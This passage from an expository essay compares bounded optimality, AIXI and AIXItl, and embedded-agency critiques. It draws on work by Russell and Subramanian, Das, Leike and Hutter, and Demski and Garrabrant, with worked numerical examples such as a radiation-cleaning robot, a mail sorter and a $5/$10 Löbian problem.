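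Wyeth's example, which Samuel Alexander suggested, is a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site. In some rooms, radiation may flip bits in its computer and make it misbehave. Suppose a visit to such a room is worth 10 if the robot works properly and −100 if it does not, and radiation causes a failure in three visits out of ten. A visit is then worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 100 = −23 on average. AIXI values it at 10, however fast its computer is, because it plans as though it will choose its own actions once inside. Wyeth says AIXI would keep going back, each time planning to behave properly.

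Wyeth and Hutter devised a variant, *hardened AIXI*, that recalculates at each step which actions it really chose in the past. A failure in a radioactive room then looks like the environment's response to a good decision, and AIXI can learn how its environment responds.

Wyeth also proposes *self-reflective AIXI*, which uses a reflective oracle to predict its own actions and plans only the next one. Such an agent can learn that it tends to misbehave in certain rooms, but it may trust itself too little elsewhere. For example, an excellent swimmer that wants to reach another island may never jump into the water if it is not sure that it would then choose to swim. An agent that planned its whole route would jump, but it would also go back into the radioactive room. Wyeth tried to prove that self-reflective AIXI is nearly optimal if it trusts itself enough, but later marked the proof as broken.

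Bounded optimality also leaves out damage. If the designer let the environment alter *l* and *I*(*t*), a program that avoided radiation or kept spare copies of its code would have a higher value than one that did neither. Orseau and Ring's definition needs no such additions, but someone has to specify an environment that includes the heat, the inspectors and the radiation.

| Effect of computing or on the computer | Bounded optimality | AIXItl | Environment-computed agent |
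|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Part of the model | Left out, since the environment waits for each vote | Part of the model |
| Heat | Requires heat as an output of the machine | Unavoidable, since every candidate runs in every cycle | Part of the model |
| Inspection | Requires an environment that can read the program and its internal state | Requires an output that can rewrite the agent's code | Part of the model |
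| Damage to code | Requires an environment that can change the program and its internal state | Left out, since the agent plans as though its code will stay the same | Part of the model |

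## Who searches for the best program, and with what knowledge?

Someone has to find a bounded optimal program before it can run, and the time spent finding it doesn't affect its value. AIXItl does its own searching, but this doesn't lower its reward either, because it finishes its search for proofs before its first action and its environment waits during every vote.

### The cost of finding the program

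The two searches can be equally large. A designer with no better method would have to test all 2<sup>2<sup>26</sup></sup> programs for the chess computer with eight megabytes of memory. With a length limit of 2<sup>26</sup> bits, AIXItl would run about that many programs in every cycle.

Suppose instead that programs have only 20 bits, so that there are about a million of them. Each takes 1 millisecond per move, and a chess game lasts 40 moves. A designer who tests every program in 1,000 games needs about 16 months of computing. AIXItl needs nearly 12 hours for one game, so it has used as much computing as the designer after 1,000 games. From then on, the designer's program uses a twenty-fifth of a second per game, while AIXItl still uses 12 hours. (These figures leave out the opponents' thinking time and AIXItl's search for proofs.)

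AIXItl is a complete algorithm, but it needs too much computation for anyone to run it at a useful length limit. The definition of bounded optimality does not provide a practical general method for finding the best program. Russell and Subramanian give a method only for special cases, such as their sequences of rules.

The search can be hard even there. The table in their dynamic programming method grows with the sum of the running times. They cite a result by John Binder about a designer who can learn the distribution of deadlines only by asking for its value one moment at a time. In the worst case, every method needs exponentially many questions. For example, if the rules take 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, every selection of rules finishes at a different moment, so 40 rules have about a trillion possible finishing times. A designer who accepts a nearly optimal sequence can avoid this exponential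 growth by rounding the running times.

*From Grind to Grasp* proposes measuring the value of a finished search by the length of the shortest additional input that would let the agent reach a required level of performance on a task within a given budget of work. For the mail sorter, such an input could be a short list of networks in the right order. The machine could then start sorting at once instead of using part of its budget to find a good order.

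### Das's two objections

Das thinks bounded optimality is the right goal but raises two objections. The best program depends on the problems the designer expects the agent to face, and it is not obvious how to choose them. Even for a fixed set of problems, finding the best program is usually intractable. Das concludes that bounded optimality only moves the burden of being rational from the agent to the designer, though it seems more sensible to ask a designer to solve one difficult optimisation than to ask the agent to solve a new one at every decision.

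Das gives the example of an agent called Mary, who sees 100 cases one after another and predicts yes or no for each. She learns the right answer immediately after each prediction and scores 1 if she was correct. A perfectly rational Mary would start with a probability for every possible relation between cases and answers and revise all of them after each case, which takes far too much computing. Many faster learning methods exist, but none is clearly the best in every domain. So even knowing Mary's exact computing limits is not enough to determine which program she should run.

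The problem gets harder when an agent's choices determine what it learns. A gambler with several slot machines has to decide whether to keep playing the one that has paid best or try others that may be better. An optimal rule exists if the odds never change and winnings count for less by a constant factor with each play. The rule gives each machine a score based only on that machine's past payouts. Das says people hailed its discovery as almost miraculous. If the odds can change, or an adversary chooses the payouts, even defining the best way to play is hard.

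Das resorts to testing the best known program on realistic problems. Asymptotic bounded optimality is a more formal reply because it lets the designer make up for an imperfect program with a faster machine. It can also reduce what the designer has to know, since one universal program can work for every distribution of deadlines on a machine four times faster. But the designer still has to find a good program for each fixed deadline and know what decisions the agent will face.

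### Learning the rules from examples

Russell and Subramanian's theorems about rule sequences assume that the designer already has the rules and knows how good they are. Russell and Subramanian also consider a designer who has to learn both from training episodes. A learning algorithm receives the episodes and their utilities, then produces one rule for each possible running time, together with an estimate of the rule's quality. The algorithm makes no assumptions about what the correct decisions look like. Its goal is only to come close to the best rule that a given language can express, and for some languages a manageable number of examples is enough to do this.

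Theorem 7 limits how much the designer loses by using learned rules:

$$
V(l, M, \mathbf{E}) \ge V(l_{\text{opt}}, M, \mathbf{E}) - (\epsilon + 2\epsilon_q)
$$

This holds with a probability greater than 1 − *m*(δ + δ<sub>q</sub>). The terms have the following meanings:

- *l*<sub>opt</sub> is the best sequence of the best possible rules, and *m* is the number of rules in it.
- *l* is the sequence that looks best to the designer, given the learned rules and their estimated qualities.
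- ε is the most by which a learned rule falls short of the best rule with the same running time, except with probability δ.
- ε<sub>q</sub> is the largest error in the estimate of a rule's quality, except with probability δ<sub>q</sub>.

The limit accounts for two losses. Replacing each rule in *l*<sub>opt</sub> with the learned rule that has the same running time reduces the sequence's value by at most ε, because that value is a weighted average of the rules' qualities. The designer may still prefer another sequence because of errors in the estimates. That choice can lose another 2ε<sub>q</sub>, since the estimate for the better sequence may be too low by ε<sub>q</sub> and the estimate for the worse one too high by the same amount.

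Suppose that each learned network in the mail sorter is at most 2 percentage points less accurate at reading zip codes than the best network of its speed, and that the estimates of accuracy are off by at most 3 points. The designer then loses at most 0.02 + 2 × 0.03 = 0.08 in utility per letter. By a standard statistical bound, a test on about 4,200 letters keeps the error in one network's estimated accuracy within 3 points with 99.9% probability. Halving the error requires four times as many letters.

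If the best sequence has three networks and δ and δ<sub>q</sub> are both 0.001, the theorem gives a probability above 99.4%. This seems too high, because the designer chooses among all 40 networks, and a poor network outside the best sequence may be chosen because it was overestimated. Using *m* = 40 instead of 3 gives a safer figure of 92%.

Theorem 7 partly answers Das's objection about expected problems, because the designer no longer needs a full description of the decisions the agent will face. A sample from the agent's environment is enough, provided that environment stays the same. The designer still needs to know the distribution of deadlines, though Russell and Subramanian expect that the result could be extended to learn this too. They present the theorem mainly as an illustration.

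The learner in this theorem is outside the agent. The limit applies to the finished program, so it doesn't count letters missorted during training or the learner's computing time. Das stresses that an agent learning on its own in the world bears the consequences of its experiments and failures. Russell and Subramanian add that such an agent may have no stable best program if its program is too small for its environment. It would have to adapt to the near future and rewrite itself whenever it became obsolete. Its learning might also change which episodes it met later. AIXItl learns while it acts, and its mistakes reduce its reward, but the computing time it needs to learn does not.

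### Training a model to reason less

Training a language model is also a search for a program, carried out by someone outside that program. In *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, De Sabbata, Sumers and Griffiths (2024) trained models with a reward that penalises unnecessary reasoning. They used expert iteration, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from the best ones. They report, according to *How should LLM agents spend their test time compute*, that the trained models generated roughly 20 to 37% fewer tokens while performing as well on the tasks.

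Although the title refers to metareasoning, this training resembles bounded optimality with a fixed time penalty, because it adjusts the whole program to improve an average score that includes a penalty for thinking. The saving doesn't show that the models are bounded optimal, since some other program might do better on the same hardware. The score also leaves out the computing used for training. If training used as much computing as generating 3 billion tokens and saved 300 tokens per question, it would take 10 million questions to save as much computing as the training used.

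*On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses policies that a computer can calculate within a fixed number of steps. It proves that policies allowed more steps can solve a broader range of problems, even without training on many tasks. It also proves that the best policy with a smaller limit does as well as an unrestricted one on every training task. That policy may still fail on longer tasks. A designer who tested only short tasks could not distinguish the two policies, so the choice of expected problems is as important as Das suggests.

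### Beliefs about the environment

Bounded optimality takes the probabilities of different environments as given. If they are wrong, the designer may install a worse program, and how much worse depends on the case. Suppose a designer expects the deadline within 10 seconds and installs *r*<sub>1</sub> followed by *r*<sub>2</sub>, but the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time up to 20 seconds. That program is worth 0.375, compared with 0.455 for *r*<sub>3</sub>. A designer who makes the opposite mistake installs *r*<sub>3</sub> and gets 0.21 instead of 0.25. But if the deadline always falls within 5 seconds, *r*<sub>3</sub> is worth nothing, while *r*<sub>1</sub> would have been worth 0.12.

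Such beliefs still matter in AIXItl, even though its universal prior includes every computable environment. The prior gives more weight to shorter programs, and a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Hutter's definition therefore requires a *reference machine*, a universal computer that fixes the language.

The choice of reference machine matters little for pure prediction. A program written for one machine also runs on another if a translator comes with it, which adds at most the translator's length. Changing the machine therefore changes the number of prediction errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that no such guarantee is possible for AIXI in general.

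One of their examples makes AIXI indifferent between its actions. Suppose the agent chooses once between two actions. The reference machine reads the first bit of every environment program as an instruction to leave the agent's action alone or swap it for the other one. Every program that rewards one action then has an equally long counterpart that rewards the other by the same amount. Both actions have the same expected reward, so AIXI may take either. This works for any fixed number of successive actions if the machine reads one bit for each.

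In another example, Leike and Hutter use a *dogmatic prior* to make AIXI follow an arbitrary computable rule for choosing actions, such as "do nothing". The prior gives a large weight to an environment that looks normal while the agent obeys the rule but gives it zero reward forever once it disobeys. If all other possibilities together have a tenth of that weight, disobeying is worth at most 0.1 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.09, when the highest possible value is 1. AIXI will therefore do nothing for as long as it expects more than 0.1 from doing nothing. While it obeys, it never learns whether disobeying would really end its rewards, because its observations are the same either way.

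Such an AIXI can score almost as badly as possible when judged by a different universal prior. Conversely, some universal prior makes doing nothing almost the best policy. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory because it depends on the reference machine, although making the agent explore more can reduce the problem.

Their proofs concern AIXI, but AIXItl uses the same definition of expected reward. Under the dogmatic prior above, a valid candidate that was about to disobey could claim at most about 0.09. A candidate that obeyed and could justify a claim of 0.15 would beat it in every vote, and raising the length or time limit would not change this. The choice of language also affects how much computation AIXItl needs. If a good agent program is 20 bits longer in another language, the length limit has to be 20 bits higher, and AIXItl has to run about a million times as many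 candidates.

These priors are contrived. Leike and Hutter call the machine in the first example unnatural because its shortest program is longer than the agent's life. An ordinary programming language would probably not put most of its weight on a punishing environment. But nobody has found a natural reference machine that rules out such cases.

Bounded optimality also depends on a machine, M, but this is the computer the agent will run on, so the designer can look up its speed and memory. The designer could also hold a dogmatic belief about the environment, but can run a trial of a program that acts against that belief before installing one. AIXI can test such a belief only by risking its own future reward.

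### The view from outside the agent

In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Garrabrant object to standards applied from outside the world. They say that Orseau and Ring's definition relies on a kind of superintelligent designer who looks at reality from outside and chooses an agent to put into it. An agent that is part of the world cannot step outside it "to think about how to think". The objection also applies to bounded optimality, which ranks whole programs from outside the world too.

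In a simple example, an agent has to choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. It knows its own program and searches for proofs about what each choice would bring. If it finds none, it takes the $10. If it found a proof of the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing", it would take the $5, which would make the first half true. The second half would also be true, because the agent would not take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.

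A proof of the statement would therefore make it true. By Löb's theorem, a logical system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself. An agent that searches long enough finds the proof and takes the $5, and further thought does not correct the error.

The example is easy for a designer outside it, who sees that one program gets $10 and the other gets $5, and installs the first. Demski and Garrabrant reply that a designer who imagines replacing one program with another has already divided the world into an agent and everything else, and that making this division is most of the work. An agent that reasons about itself as part of the world has to make the division on its own.

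They also describe a card game in which it helps to choose a whole policy in advance. Alice receives a high or a low card and may show it to Bob, who then states how likely it is to be high. She loses nothing if Bob is certain it is low, 25 cents if he thinks both are equally likely, and $1 if he is certain it is high. When she has a low card, showing it costs her nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob knows that a hidden card is high, so she loses 50 cents on average. If she committed to never showing a card, she would lose only 25 cents.

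*Updateless decision theory* applies this idea inside the agent, which does whatever it would have committed to before it learned anything. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this works only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation, but a realistic agent has to be able to think of new ones. Das's objection about expected problems is that designers cannot foresee everything either.

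Russell chose the outside view deliberately. Das reports that Russell described bounded optimality in 1997 as stepping "outside the agent", which avoids the regress of thinking about thinking. Russell considered perfect rationality about one's own deliberation unattainable, and saw no use in eventually reaching the right answer about it.

The regress can return for the designer, who also has limited time and must decide when to stop searching for a better program. The definition of bounded optimality doesn't cover this decision. In practice the problem is smaller for the designer than for an agent in the middle of a decision, because the designer searches once and may use the result millions of times.

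Russell's argument does not fully answer Demski and Garrabrant. They want to understand what good reasoning is for an agent inside the world, as AIXI explains it for an agent outside, and they aren't asking for an algorithm that someone could run. Bounded optimality is a standard for the results of reasoning, and a program that took the $10 by reflex, without reasoning about itself, would meet it.
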